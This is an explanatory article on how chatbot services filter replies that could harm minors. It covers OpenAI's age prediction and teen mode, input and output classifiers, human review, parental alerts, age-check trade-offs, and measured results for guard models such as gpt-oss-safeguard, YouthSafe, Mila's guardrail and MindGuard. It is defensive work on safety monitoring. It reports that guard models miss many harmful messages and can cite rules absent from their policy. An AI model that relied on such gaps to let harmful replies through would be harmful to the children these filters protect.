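# Real-time filtering and correction of chatbot replies that could harm minors

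## What the systems guard against and how a chat message passes through them

Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude are programs that converse in ordinary language. They will discuss almost any subject, and many of their users are children. Real-time filtering means that software checks these conversations as they happen for signs that a message or a reply could do harm, then stops the reply, changes it or calls in a person. Adults' chats are checked too, but OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, applies stricter rules to minors, citing in *Our approach to age prediction* (2026) how teenagers differ from adults in judging risk, controlling impulses and responding to their peers.

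Two thirds (67%) of American children aged 9 to 17 had used a chatbot, according to a March 2026 survey of 1,204 children for *AI Use by Tweens and Teens* (2026), a report from Common Sense Media, the children's media nonprofit that runs the Youth AI Safety Institute. The share was 58% among those aged 9 to 12, 71% among those aged 13 to 15 and 77% among 16- and 17-year-olds. ChatGPT was far ahead of its rivals, with 40% of all the children naming it as the AI they used most. The institute summarised a second survey, of 1,211 children, that October in *Almost half of tweens have used an AI chatbot or companion* (2026). The figure for the youngest group was lower, a little under half, perhaps because the children were asked about their free time. Even so, 36% of nine-year-olds had used a chatbot, though the most popular ones officially require users to be 13. Among teenagers, 47% used AI at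 least weekly.

### How a chatbot writes a reply

A chatbot's language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks. To produce a reply, the model takes in the conversation so far (every user message and earlier reply, each of which counts as one turn) and computes how likely each possible next token is. The software picks one, adds it to the text and runs the model again, repeating this until the reply is complete. Many services show the words as they are generated, which is called streaming, so the user may read the first sentence before the model has generated the last.

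The software picks each word partly by chance from several plausible ones, so the same question can get different answers at different times. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed* gives the example of a sentence about which way a woman turned instead of left, where "right", "around" and "back" would all fit.

Variation between replies hardly matters for a homework question, but refusals are also generated token by token, and they vary too. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) tested small open models by repeating the same prompts with different random seeds. The decision to refuse flipped between runs at a mean rate of 7.8% at temperature zero, the setting with the least randomness, and 19.4% at a temperature of 1.0. A single run agreed with the verdict from repeated runs only 92.5% of the time, so a safety test that tries each prompt once can mislead. These models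 had 7 to 12 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), and the paper leaves open whether much larger models are more consistent. If larger models share even some of this variability, a chatbot that refused a dangerous request yesterday may answer it today, even though nobody has changed anything.

That is a good reason to put separate checks around the model. They can run on the user's message before the model starts, on the partial reply while the model is writing, or on the finished reply.

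### The harms at issue

The most serious case is a reply that encourages suicide or self-harm, or gives instructions for it. Other replies encourage disordered eating by promoting extreme thinness or unhealthy diets, or by shaming a teenager's body. Chatbots can also encourage users to try dangerous online challenges. In roleplay, the chatbot plays a character in a story that the user steers, and a minor's story may turn sexual, romantic or violent. A teenager may also come to depend emotionally on the chatbot and neglect friends and family.

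Software can apply such lists only once they are written as rules. OpenAI published six sets of these rules for outside developers in *Helping developers build safer AI experiences for teens* (2026). They cover harmful body ideals, dangerous activities, roleplay, graphic violence, graphic sexual content and age-restricted goods. Developers use them with a guard model, a separate classifier that judges whether a message or reply breaks a safety policy. *ChatGPT teen safety* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI's principles for under-18 users also call for extra care when a teenager asks the chatbot to keep unsafe behaviour secret. The limits keep changing. According to the same source, the company announced in October 2026 that minors would get less practical information about weapons.

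Some of these harms, such as instructions for self-harm, can be recognised from a single reply. Emotional dependence is harder to catch this way. A warm answer to a lonely fourteen-year-old breaks no rule, but similar answers every night for two months may leave the child with fewer people to talk to. When OpenAI released its rule sets, Mathilde Cerioli, chief scientist of the research group everyone.ai, called content policies a first step. Her group has written a separate policy on the chatbot's behaviour, which addresses risks such as exclusivity and overreliance.

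A pattern can also change what a single message means. An ordinary practical question reads differently if the same person spoke of despair an hour earlier, or in another chat last week. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) deals with these cases. Replies can also do harm without containing anything forbidden. In one of OpenAI's examples, a user who has not slept for two nights says he is invincible and can drive around the clock. A chatbot that responds with friendly curiosity could strengthen the delusion.

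Many children have the kinds of conversations with chatbots where filtering matters. Common Sense Media found that 37% of children who use AI had discussed feelings or personal problems with it, and a quarter of those children sometimes felt that AI understood them better than most people do. Among children who use chatbots, 17% had seen something they thought was not OK or not meant for their age, and only a third of them told a trusted adult. A company that relied on complaints would therefore miss most problems, so detection is left largely to software.

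### One message through the chain

OpenAI described its safeguards in *Helping people when they need it most* on 26 August 2025, after several people had used ChatGPT during acute crises. Some of these cases have led to lawsuits. OpenAI has added to the safeguards repeatedly since. Suppose a fifteen-year-old whose account is linked to a parent's writes that life no longer seems worth living.

Age setting comes before any of this. In August 2025 OpenAI gave extra protection to users it knew to be under 18. In January 2026 it began to roll out age prediction, which estimates whether someone is a minor from the age of the account, hours of activity, patterns of use and the user's stated age. OpenAI says that it applies the safer settings when it is unsure. Since August 2026 it has put such accounts into a teen mode, announced in *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026). The Youth AI Safety Institute's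 *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* describes this mode as a bundle of settings, prompts, classifiers and interface features that OpenAI switches on for these accounts. It does not use a separate model for teenagers. Age setting determines how strict the later stages are, but it cannot detect that a particular message is a cry for help. A fifteen-year-old whom the system takes for an adult therefore gets weaker protection in those stages.

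The input filter comes next and checks what the user has written. OpenAI's *Keeping Users Safe in the Age of AI* (2025) says that classifiers assess text, images and audio in real time. A filter can block a message, flag the conversation for human review, or reroute the message to a different model. By October 2025, OpenAI was using a router to send the sensitive parts of conversations, such as those with signs of acute distress, to models it expected to handle them better. The teenager's message is the kind that should trigger rerouting.

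The model then writes its answer, guided by its safety training. OpenAI says that since early 2023 it has trained its models to withhold self-harm instructions and shift into supportive language. The models also direct people who express suicidal intent to professional help, through the 988 crisis line in the United States and Samaritans in Britain. A newer method, safe completion, trains the model to withhold the dangerous part of an answer and help with the rest. The model has an advantage over a filter that checks one message at a time, because it works from the whole conversation. But its answers are subject to chance, as described above, and OpenAI admits that the training can become less reliable in long chats.

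Until recently, the model could also miss warning signs from a user's earlier chats. In May 2026 OpenAI announced safety summaries, which are short, temporary notes on earlier signs of risk. The model receives them when they are relevant to a serious concern. If our teenager had hinted at self-harm two days before, the model might now have a note of it.

The output filter checks what the model has written. In the August 2025 description, classifiers identify replies that go against the model's safety training and the system blocks them automatically, with stronger protection for minors and logged-out users. The filter doesn't have to infer the teenager's intent to catch a reply that contains dangerous instructions. It is much less useful against replies that are merely cold or miss the point of the message.

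Correction is what the system does instead of showing a harmful reply. The chatbot may try to calm the situation, decline to give harmful details or direct the user to people who can help. In 2025 ChatGPT already suggested breaks during very long sessions, and the teen mode has added its own break reminders and cues that the user is talking to an AI. Correction can improve the next reply but can't undo the effect of anything the teenager has already read.

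The steps so far are automatic, but a conversation that the software flags may go to human review. According to OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), reviewers see the flagged exchange, the conversation around it and any relevant behaviour over time. They can dismiss the case, find a breach of the rules or escalate the case for closer investigation. The review that OpenAI described in August 2025 covered users who planned to harm others. A month later, the company set up a small team to examine signs that a teenager might be thinking of self-harm (*Introducing parental controls*, 2025).

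If a reviewer finds the danger serious, the parent may get an alert by email, text message or phone notification. In July 2026, OpenAI said it would also tell parents when it bans a linked teenager over violence, as Moon reported in *OpenAI will start notifying parents if their teen has been kicked off* (2026). It added alerts about eating disorders in August. The parent learns the type of concern and where to find support, but sees none of the conversation. OpenAI's *Managing parental controls in ChatGPT* warns that the alerts "are not real-time monitoring" and may miss cases. They also require the accounts to be linked, and the teenager can remove the link at any time, though the parent then gets a notice.

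A dangerous reply reaches the user only if both the model's training and the output filter fail to stop it. An alert to parents, however, requires every step to work. The accounts must be linked, the software must flag the chat and a reviewer must agree that it is serious. If the software caught 80% of serious cases and reviewers confirmed 90% of those (both figures are invented), parents with linked accounts would hear about 72% of serious cases. The share across all families would be lower because some never link their accounts.

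### How to measure a filter

A typical classifier gives each message a risk score, and the system acts when the score is above a set threshold. OpenAI acknowledged in August 2025 that some content had slipped through, usually because its classifier underestimated how severe the content was, and said that it was adjusting its thresholds. Whether an adjustment of this sort is an improvement depends on what one counts. Take an invented filter that checks 1,000 messages, of which 100 are harmful:

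| | Harmful messages | Harmless messages | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 80 | 45 | 125 |
| Not flagged | 20 | 855 | 875 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

Recall is the share of harmful messages that the filter flags, here 80 out of 100, or 80%. Precision is the share of flagged messages that are harmful, here 80 out of 125, or 64%. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless messages that the filter flags, here 45 out of 900, or 5%. It is easily confused with the share of flagged messages that are harmless, which is 45 out of 125, or 36%. A company could truthfully advertise a 5% false-positive rate even though more than a third of the flagged messages its reviewers see are harmless.

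Lowering the threshold makes the filter act on weaker signs. It might then catch 90 of the harmful messages but also flag 90 harmless ones. Recall would rise to 90%, the false-positive rate would double to 10%, and precision would drop to 50%. In real traffic, far fewer than one message in ten is harmful, so precision would be much lower at either setting. Because changing the threshold can make the same classifier look better or worse, the people who run the filter have to decide whether they would rather miss harmful messages or flag harmless ones. OpenAI has said that it expects to send some parental alerts when there is no real danger, and that it prefers this to staying silent.

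## Deciding whether the user is a minor

Before a service can apply stricter filtering to teenagers, it has to decide which users are teenagers. Messages rarely reveal the writer's age, so the service usually makes this decision in advance for the whole account. If it classifies a fourteen-year-old as an adult, the output filter can work as designed and still allow a violent roleplay that the teen settings would have blocked. An adult classified as a teenager loses access to material she is entitled to and has to prove her age to get it back.

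The consequences of misjudging a user's age depend on what the service does with that judgment. *Age Assurance Online*, a technical assessment for the Knight-Georgetown Institute (Rescorla, Arnao and Cooper, 2026), distinguishes services that give minors safer defaults from services that shut them out. ChatGPT gives teenagers safer defaults but lets them keep their accounts and most features. After several lawsuits, Character.AI, where users talk to invented characters, announced that it would shut under-18s out of its main product, open-ended chats, by 25 November 2025 (Nolan, 2025, in Fortune). A teenager has much more reason to lie about his age to a service that will shut him out than to one that will let him keep most features.

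### Stated age, prediction and proof

Asking for a date of birth costs almost nothing and excludes nobody, but it relies on honesty. Rescorla and colleagues cite research for Ofcom, the British communications regulator, on children with social media accounts. Two fifths of those aged 8 to 12 were registered as at least 16, and a third of those aged 8 to 17 were registered as at least 18. Parents are often involved. An Australian report found that parents or carers had helped in 77% of cases. A stated age under 18 is still useful, because a user who says they are 14 has little reason to lie. OpenAI puts anyone who gives an age from 13 to 17 straight into teen mode.

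Checking a government ID is far more accurate, because it shows a date of birth. But someone can borrow an ID, and many people don't have one. If the cut-off is 18, not having an ID mostly hurts adults, because they are the ones who have to prove their age. If the cut-off were 13, ChatGPT's minimum age, it would hurt children, few of whom have an ID. A chatbot company can therefore enforce a cut-off of 18 fairly strictly if it is willing to demand documents, but it has no good way to tell a twelve-year-old from a thirteen-year-old.

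Face-scanning software needs only a camera to estimate a user's age from a selfie or short video, but its estimates are least reliable close to 18, where the service most needs them to be accurate. When the American standards institute NIST tested 33 such systems on photographs of visa applicants, the best were wrong by 2.7 years on average. Software from Yoti, a British age-check company, does better on sharper phone pictures, with an average error of about one year for 18-year-olds. That error is still too large to reliably separate 17-year-olds from 18-year-olds, whose faces look much alike. In an Australian trial, Yoti's software judged 25% of 17-year-olds to be over 18 and more than half of 18-year-olds to be under 18.

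Services can add a buffer by passing only people who look, for example, 21 or older and sending the rest to a document check. This keeps out more minors but turns away more young adults. Rescorla and colleagues report that age estimates are more accurate for lighter-skinned users and that, in most of NIST's tests, errors are larger for women.

Age prediction asks nothing of the user. It works from the account's history, which means that it can't judge someone on a first visit. Rescorla and colleagues consider it a possible backup and a poor primary check for that reason. Their assessment of the methods comes out roughly like this:

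| | Stated age | Age prediction | Face scan | Government ID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | High if the user is honest | Unknown | Poor near 18 | High |
| Works on a first visit | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| What the user gives up | A claim or a birthdate | A profile of behaviour | A picture of the face | Usually name and birthdate |

Companies combine several methods to decide whether a user is a minor. They start with the age the user states, override it if the predicted age differs, and reserve face scans and identity documents for users who dispute the result.

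### OpenAI's system, step by step

OpenAI's current help page, *Age prediction in ChatGPT*, adds the general topics a user discusses to the signals already mentioned (account age, hours of activity, patterns of use and stated age). None of these signals proves much alone. A nurse on night shifts may be online at the same hours as a teenager who can't sleep, and a father helping with algebra may ask the same questions as his daughter. A machine-learning model combines the signals. OpenAI has not said how much each one counts, but it says it is learning from the rollout which ones improve accuracy.

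The promise to apply the safer settings in doubtful cases goes back to OpenAI's *Building towards age prediction* (2025), which also applied it to users about whom the company has incomplete information. This is hard to do because a new account has almost no history, so following the promise literally would start every new adult user in teen mode.

Other services differ in how they treat users whose age is uncertain. According to the digital rights group EFF, the chat platform Discord planned a system that might place users in a teen experience if it had too little information about them. YouTube, according to Rescorla and colleagues, starts anyone who claims to be 18 or over without restrictions but may add them later. ChatGPT seems closer to YouTube in practice, at least for the Youth AI Safety Institute's test accounts, which were registered as adults and never switched to teen mode.

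If the estimate is under 18, the account stays active but its settings change. The user gets an email and a prompt to verify their age. Teen mode then limits the sensitive content described earlier, and a teenager cannot turn that setting off. OpenAI also stops showing advertisements. OpenAI's *Strong Teen Safety Protections* adds that ChatGPT Atlas, the company's browser, hides explicit links in search results for teenagers by default. These changes can apply to an account that previously had adult settings, regardless of the date of birth the user gave at sign-up. Age prediction doesn't link the account to a parent's, so it does not by itself trigger parental alerts.

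An adult who wants to appeal opens the account settings, selects the age category and starts a check with Persona, an outside identity-verification company. Persona asks for a live selfie, a government ID or both, depending on the country. If it confirms that the user is an adult, ChatGPT removes the teen protections and OpenAI stops running age prediction on the account. If the check suggests that the user is a minor, the protections can stay or come back. Verification is not available on every account, but adults moved into teen mode by an updated prediction can use it at any time.

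Like other face scans, the selfie check is less reliable for users close to 18. Paravision, which makes the age-estimation software in Persona's product, reported that Persona's average error in the Australian trial was 1.56 years and called this the best result there. An error of that size hardly matters for a 40-year-old, but an 18-year-old may well need to show an ID, and some 17-year-olds will probably pass as adults.

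### Published error rates, and two other companies

The only figure for OpenAI's system comes from the press. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode*, which drew on the Wall Street Journal, the system at times classed about 12% of minors as adults. The same article put ChatGPT's under-18 users at about 100 million a week, so the system would miss about 12 million if the rate held for all of them. That assumption is very uncertain because the article doesn't make clear whether the 12% includes teenagers who gave their true age at sign-up, whose ages hardly needed predicting. The article also doesn't give the ages of the missed users, which matter because mostly missing 17-year-olds is a much smaller problem than missing 13-year-olds at the same rate.

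There seems to be no comparable public figure for adults whom OpenAI wrongly restricts. TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s new age-detection feature is misfiring* reported that some adults had been placed in teen mode, which shows that the error happens but not how often. Discord tells its users that "a small percent" of accounts will be placed in the wrong group.

*Ensuring a safer online experience for U.S. kids and teens* (Brooks, 2025) announced that Google would use a similar system, estimating age from signals already attached to an account, such as searches and the kinds of videos watched on YouTube. An account with ten years of searches contains far more evidence than a month-old chatbot account. Google's chatbot, Gemini, applies content filters to accounts that Google believes belong to minors. As at OpenAI, the user gets a notice and can correct a wrong estimate with an ID or a selfie. Google's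 announcement included no error rates. Android Authority found many complaints on Reddit from adults whom YouTube had taken for minors, but these don't show how often the system is wrong, because people it judged correctly have little reason to post.

PiunikaWeb (2025) described the order of Character.AI's age checks during the American rollout. The company first analyses account data, and adults it recognises this way don't have to do anything. A user who disputes an under-18 verdict can take a selfie, and Persona asks for an ID only if the selfie fails. The sequence is much like OpenAI's, but an adult mistaken for a minor loses open-ended chat altogether on Character.AI, rather than getting a more cautious chatbot as on ChatGPT.

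### What moving the threshold does

Suppose a service has a million accounts, 100,000 of them belonging to minors. Its model gives each account a score from 0 to 1 for how likely its owner is to be under 18, and the service puts any account that scores above a threshold into teen mode. The rates below are assumptions, although the 12% in the second row matches the reported figure.

| Threshold | Minors missed | Adults restricted | Adults as a share of teen mode |
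|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 30,000 (30%) | 9,000 (1%) | 11% |
| 0.5 | 12,000 (12%) | 45,000 (5%) | 34% |
| 0.3 | 5,000 (5%) | 135,000 (15%) | 59% |
| 0.1 | 1,000 (1%) | 360,000 (40%) | 78% |

Each step down the table restricts more adults per additional minor protected than the step before. Going from 0.7 to 0.5 protects 18,000 more minors and restricts 36,000 more adults, or two adults for each minor. The next step restricts about 13 adults for each additional minor, and the last one 56. Adults outnumber minors nine to one in this example, so even a small error rate among adults means restricting many of them.

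Appeals reduce the number of adults wrongly restricted, but they also let some minors out of teen mode. Suppose that, at a threshold of 0.5, half of the 45,000 restricted adults verify their age. The other 22,500 stay in teen mode, some because they don't mind it and others because they won't show their face to a stranger. Suppose also that 10,000 seventeen-year-olds in teen mode try the selfie check. If a quarter of them pass, as happened with Yoti's software in Australia without a buffer, another 2,500 minors get adult settings, and the number missed rises from 12,000 to 14,500. The company can make the selfie check stricter, but then more adults will need to show documents.

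A low threshold for treating a user as a minor is easier to defend for ChatGPT than for Character.AI, because an adult restricted by mistake on ChatGPT loses little. It would be easier still to defend if adults could correct the mistake without disclosing private information.

### The privacy objection

Critics object to the profiling as well as to the documents. Users shared their searches or conversations with the company to get a service, and may not expect it to use them to infer their age. Rescorla and colleagues also point out that a company that needs users' behavioural history has a reason to keep it. Chatbot histories can be unusually intimate, since the topics supplied to an age model can include a user's divorce or diagnosis.

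*What YouTube’s AI “Age Estimator” Gets Wrong*, from the Surveillance Technology Oversight Project, argues that uploading an ID links a person's real identity to their online one, and that a store of such records attracts hackers even if the company never misuses it. It cites a recent breach at an age-verification provider. The burden of showing ID falls mostly on adults whom the software mistook for minors, since adults it judged correctly are never asked.

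The companies say they see very little of the data used to check age. OpenAI says that Persona deletes the ID or selfie within seven days and that OpenAI receives only a date of birth or an age estimate. According to PiunikaWeb (2025), Character.AI has said that it never has direct access to IDs and that Persona keeps them for one week. Google says that its method collects no additional data and doesn't share detailed user information with all apps and websites. OpenAI also concedes that teenagers' safety conflicts with privacy and freedom, and says it puts safety first.

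These are real limits, but the user has to take them on trust. Rescorla and colleagues note that, in the usual arrangement, no technical barrier stops the checking company and the service from pooling what they know. OpenAI's way out of age prediction has a catch too: a user who doesn't want the company to estimate their age can verify it with Persona, which means escaping the profile by handing over a face or an ID. (Users can also object by email.)

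A better design uses a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic method that lets a phone holding a digital ID prove that its owner is over 18 without revealing anything else. Neither the service nor the issuer of the ID can trace the check back to a person. Google has deployed a version on Android on a limited scale. The method only helps people who have a digital ID, which most places don't yet offer for this purpose.

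### Reacting to age cues without changing the account

A chatbot can also respond to what the user reveals about their age in the conversation. Suppose someone on an adult account mentions an eighth-grade test tomorrow and, a few turns later, asks how long a person can go without eating. Because the earlier message is still in its context, the model can answer as it would answer a thirteen-year-old, and a guard model that reads the whole conversation can apply the teen policy to the reply. This doesn't require building a profile of the user or asking for identification, and the account remains an adult account.

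Judging age from cues in the conversation works on the first visit, when age prediction is weakest. It also suits a shared family computer, where an account-level estimate may describe the wrong person. A mistake also does less harm. A teacher who pastes in a pupil's essay may get one overcautious conversation, while a wrong account-level prediction restricts her account until she appeals. A sensible rule would let cues tighten the safeguards but never loosen them, because a minor who wants adult answers has a reason to claim to be 30, and hardly anyone has a reason to pretend to be 13.

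Cues in a chat are an incomplete guide to age because many teenagers never mention how old they are, and a cue in one chat may be missing from the next. The model also has to act on the cue, and how much cues change models' answers needs testing. Even when the model does act, everything tied to the account, including break reminders and parental controls, stays on the adult setting. In the Youth AI Safety Institute's tests, the chatbot acknowledged that a user had said they were 13, but the account remained an adult account.

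## Classifiers that judge a complete message

Whatever age setting an account has, software still has to judge what the user and the chatbot write. The simplest guard model waits until a message or reply is complete, reads it and returns a verdict. (Monitors that judge a reply token by token work differently.)

### From a written policy to a score

Developers of a guard model first write a policy that defines which messages the system should act on. Naming a topic such as self-harm is not enough, because a teenager may mention it because of a health class, because of a friend or because she is in danger herself. People then collect example messages and label each one as safe or unsafe under the policy. Training adjusts the model's parameters so that its outputs match the labels as closely as possible.

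OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) points out that a conventional classifier never receives the written policy and has to infer the rules from what the unsafe examples have in common. If the labellers misread a rule, or their examples miss a certain case, the classifier learns the same error or gap, however good the policy is.

Real examples from teenagers are hard to get. *YouthSafe* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) recruited 15 people aged 13 to 21, who exported their chatbot histories and chose what to share. The researchers cut the resulting 344 conversations into 3,999 short exchanges. Only 918 of these carried any risk, and 25 of the 91 types of risk the researchers had listed never appeared. Language models therefore wrote most of the risky examples. GPT-4o generated the scenarios, and DeepSeek R1 wrote the dialogues because it refused less often. The models still refused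 to write some of the gravest scenarios, such as simulated child abuse, and the dataset has no examples of them.

Models also do much of the labelling. For *CRADLE Bench*, Byun, Lipschutz and colleagues (2025) had clinicians label 600 test examples covering seven kinds of crisis, from suicidal thoughts to child abuse. They labelled the roughly 4,000 training examples by majority vote among several language models, which was significantly more accurate than using any one model's labels. Voting removes the random mistakes of a single model but not mistakes that all the models share, such as not knowing a new piece of slang.

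The trained model gives each message a score, often one per category, and the operator sets the thresholds. Thresholds only work if the scores are spread out. *Guardrail Design for the Kids Help Phone Virtual Assistant*, by Lee, Chassé and colleagues, describes a filter they built at a hackathon for a Canadian crisis service for young people. One early version classed every test conversation as low-risk at a threshold of 0.50 and every one as high-risk at 0.35, because all its scores fell between those values.

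In August 2025, OpenAI admitted that a classifier sometimes underestimated how severe content was, which means it scored that content too low. Suppose the threshold is 0.50 and a harmful reply scores 0.45. Lowering the threshold to 0.40 catches it, along with any harmless replies that score between 0.40 and 0.50. But if the harmful reply scores 0.05, lower than thousands of recipes and homework answers, any threshold low enough to catch it would catch those too, so the classifier needs better training examples.

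A classifier will also miss harms that its policy leaves out. Yu and colleagues tested several general guard models on 2,921 exchanges, 63% of them risky. OpenAI's Moderation API, a classification service for developers, flagged fewer than 5% of the risky exchanges, although 91% of what it flagged was risky. Meta's Llama Guard 3 caught 8%. The best general model, Aegis, caught 45% under its own policy and 66% when the researchers gave it their list of youth risks. They then trained Aegis further on their own data to produce YouthSafe. It caught 89% of the risky exchanges, and 88% of what it flagged was risky.

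Lower thresholds would have helped the Moderation API only a little. Averaged over all levels of recall, its precision was 77%, compared with 63% for flagging exchanges at random. But the test was partly unfair to it, because the youth list includes emotional overreliance, manipulation and bad advice, which general filters mostly don't cover. YouthSafe also had the advantage of being tested on data from the same collection as its training examples, nearly three quarters of it synthetic. Even so, a general filter with high precision may miss most of what worries people about teenagers and chatbots.

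### Models that read the policy each time

In October 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard, a guard model that takes a developer's written policy as input along with the message to check. The model reasons in text before giving its verdict. Developers can change the policy by editing its text, whereas a conventional classifier would need new examples and retraining. Anyone can download the model, which comes in two sizes, with about 20 and 120 billion parameters.

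OpenAI's *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025), prepared with the nonprofit ROOST, recommends a policy with four parts: instructions, definitions, criteria for what does and doesn't break the rules, and four to six short borderline examples. Words such as "generally" and "usually" in a policy cause confusion and false alarms. The model can handle policies of about 10,000 tokens, but early tests suggested that 400 to 600 tokens work best. Putting several policies into one prompt lowers accuracy slightly, so a developer using all six of OpenAI's teen policies must choose between one cheaper, slightly less accurate check and several separate ones.

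The flexibility requires more time and computing power, because the model has to generate its reasoning before it can answer. In Lee and colleagues' tests of other models, a small classifier took about 8 milliseconds per check and a language model acting as judge took 3.3 seconds. A three-second pause before every reply would annoy most users, but changes to the judge's prompt later cut its time to about half a second.

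Reasoning doesn't guarantee a better verdict either. In OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025), the 120b model labelled 46.3% of test items correctly under several policies at once, compared with 52.2% for Safety Reasoner, the tool OpenAI uses internally. An item counted as correct only if every label was right, so accuracy on a single policy would be higher. OpenAI also found that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still outperform gpt-oss-safeguard. The model's written reasoning can contain invented content, including rules that are not in the policy, so a convincing explanation doesn't prove that the model applied the policy it was given.

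OpenAI uses two models in sequence to detect self-harm content. A small, fast classifier with high recall picks out relevant content, which Safety Reasoner then examines in detail. In some launches, safety reasoning used up to 16% of all computing power. The detailed check sometimes runs while the conversation continues, which avoids a delay but lets the user read a reply before the check finishes. The small classifier needs a low threshold for flagging content because Safety Reasoner examines only the messages it flags.

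Editing a policy is the only method fast enough for a dangerous challenge that spreads through schools in a week. Encouragement of suicide changes less over time, so collecting thousands of examples and training a small classifier can be worthwhile.

### Mila's Suicide Prevention Guardrail

Mila (2026), the Quebec AI institute, released such a classifier with ROOST on 9 July 2026, as an early version for developers to test. It is meant to stop chatbots from encouraging young people to kill themselves or telling them how. ROOST's *Mila’s Suicide Prevention Guardrail* describes it as a BERT model, a type of small language model that is good at classifying text and doesn't write replies. It runs on an ordinary computer processor and adds little delay. Developers can adjust how many missed cases and false alarms they will accept, and they can combine it with other filters. Mila and ROOST also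 published the prompts they used to generate the training data, so others can make versions for other languages.

The guardrail checks each chatbot reply on its own, without access to the user's message or earlier turns. "You're probably right" is a harmless reply to a guess about a maths problem and a terrible one to a girl who has written that nobody would miss her, but the guardrail receives the same text in both cases.

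Mila and ROOST reported two main results. On 1,200 synthetic examples that they had kept out of training, the guardrail had an F1 score of 0.99. F1 combines precision and recall into one number:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The guardrail's score of 0.99 means it missed almost no harmful replies and raised almost no false alarms, because the score is high only when precision and recall are both high. On a smaller set of handcrafted examples with indirect and coded wording, recall was about 0.89, so the guardrail missed roughly one harmful reply in nine.

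The drop most likely comes from the difference in where the examples came from. The 1,200 synthetic examples had the same origin as the training data and probably shared its vocabulary, length and tone, while the handcrafted ones were meant to be difficult. Lee and colleagues saw a similar fall with their own filter, from an F1 of 0.91 on data like its training set to 0.72 for their final system on outside conversations. The two figures for Mila's guardrail also measure different things. Recall ignores false alarms, so the 0.89 doesn't show how many harmless replies the guardrail flagged.

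Neither figure is an estimate of how well the guardrail would work in a deployed chatbot. Real replies are often long, and a harmful sentence can sit between paragraphs of sympathetic advice. ROOST lists testing on real chatbot output among the work still to do. Harmful replies are also much rarer in real traffic than in a test set, which lowers precision. Nobody knows how often real harmful replies resemble the handcrafted cases, so recall in use could be higher or lower than 0.89. ROOST reports that the guardrail consistently catches more replies that assist suicide than general guard models do. Since the filter costs little to run, that is a reasonable case for adding it to other safeguards, but a poor reason to remove any of them.

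### Telling a crisis from a difficult conversation

A filter on users' messages faces a different problem, because people who are in no danger often talk about suicide, violence and despair, especially when a chatbot offers support. Farinhas, Guerreiro and colleagues at the health company Sword Health built guard models for such conversations (*MindGuard*, 2026). They worked with clinical psychologists to define three classes: safe, self-harm risk and risk of harm to others. The two risks are separate because they call for different responses. A suicidal patient needs a risk assessment and a safety plan, while a credible threat to an identifiable person can oblige a clinician to protect that person or report the danger.

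The safe class includes many messages about distress, such as those describing symptoms of depression without suicidal thoughts or using figures of speech like "drowning in work." A past suicide attempt is safe if the user describes it as history, but counts as self-harm risk if the user connects it to present thoughts or future plans. Anger at a manager counts as venting, which is safe, unless the user has an identifiable victim in mind and an intention, a plan or the means. Worry about a friend's safety also belongs in the safe class, because the user isn't the one at risk. Each message gets its own label, so a message that withdraws an earlier threat can be labelled safe.

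These rules suit an adult in therapy better than a child. The instructions for labelling the training data classify users by what they say and plan, not by what other people do to them. A boy who writes that his stepfather hits him would count as safe unless he also seemed likely to hurt himself or someone else.

To train the models, Farinhas and colleagues wrote roughly 300 scenarios with clinical experts. GLM-4.6, a language model from the company Z.ai, played the patient, and two proprietary models fine-tuned for mental health conversations played the therapist. GLM-4.6 also labelled each patient message by a majority of five votes, which gave 5,812 labelled messages, 38% of them unsafe. For the test set, ten psychologists played patients in 25-minute chats with a therapy chatbot, and three others labelled the messages without first seeing the chatbot's answers. Of the 1,134 test messages,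 only 42 were unsafe.

The first column of results below shows how many safe messages each model flagged when its threshold was set to catch 90% of the unsafe ones. The other columns show counts of its unadjusted verdicts.

| Guard model | Safe messages flagged at 90% recall | Self-harm caught (of 20) | Harm to others caught (of 22) | Safe messages flagged (of 1,092) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3, 8B | 6.6% | 7 | 14 | 11 |
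| gpt-oss-safeguard, 20B | 82.2% | 14 | 12 | 14 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard, 120B | 8.4% | 15 | 15 | 17 |
| MindGuard, 4B | 4.1% | 14 | 22 | 40 |
| MindGuard, 8B | 3.1% | 15 | 22 | 32 |

At 90% recall, the larger MindGuard model raised fewer than half as many false alarms as the best general model in the table. In its ordinary verdicts, it caught 15 of the 20 self-harm messages, the same number as the larger gpt-oss-safeguard model, but flagged nearly twice as many safe messages. In these counts, it did better only at recognising danger to others. Its performance is still impressive for a model with a fifteenth of the parameters. Because the test had only 20 self-harm messages, its true recall for self-harm could plausibly be between about 53% and 89%.

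The 82.2% for the smaller gpt-oss-safeguard seems inconsistent with its 14 false alarms. A likely explanation is that a model that reasons before it answers gives most messages a very high or very low score, even when its verdict is wrong. Lowering the threshold then hardly helps until the model flags almost everything. Developers who want higher recall from such a model will probably do better to rewrite the policy.

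Farinhas and colleagues also tested the guard models in simulated conversations. A language model playing a patient began with ordinary stress and later introduced a crisis, and a warning from the guard model instructed the chatbot to respond to the danger. Without a guard model, one of the chatbots continued without responding to the crisis in 25.1% of conversations. The smaller MindGuard cut this to 7.6%, and the larger gpt-oss-safeguard to about 14%. GLM-4.6, which had labelled MindGuard's training data, also judged these outcomes, which may have favoured MindGuard.

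All seven patient characters in the test data were adults, aged 26 to 68. How well MindGuard would understand a fourteen-year-old is anyone's guess.

### Choosing what to detect in young people's messages

Lompo (2026) designed an input filter specifically for young users of a virtual assistant in English and French. It looks for nine signals. Seven concern the user's own situation: suicidal thoughts, self-harm, eating disorders, substance use, abuse, neglect and bullying. The other two are worry about someone else and testing how the chatbot reacts.

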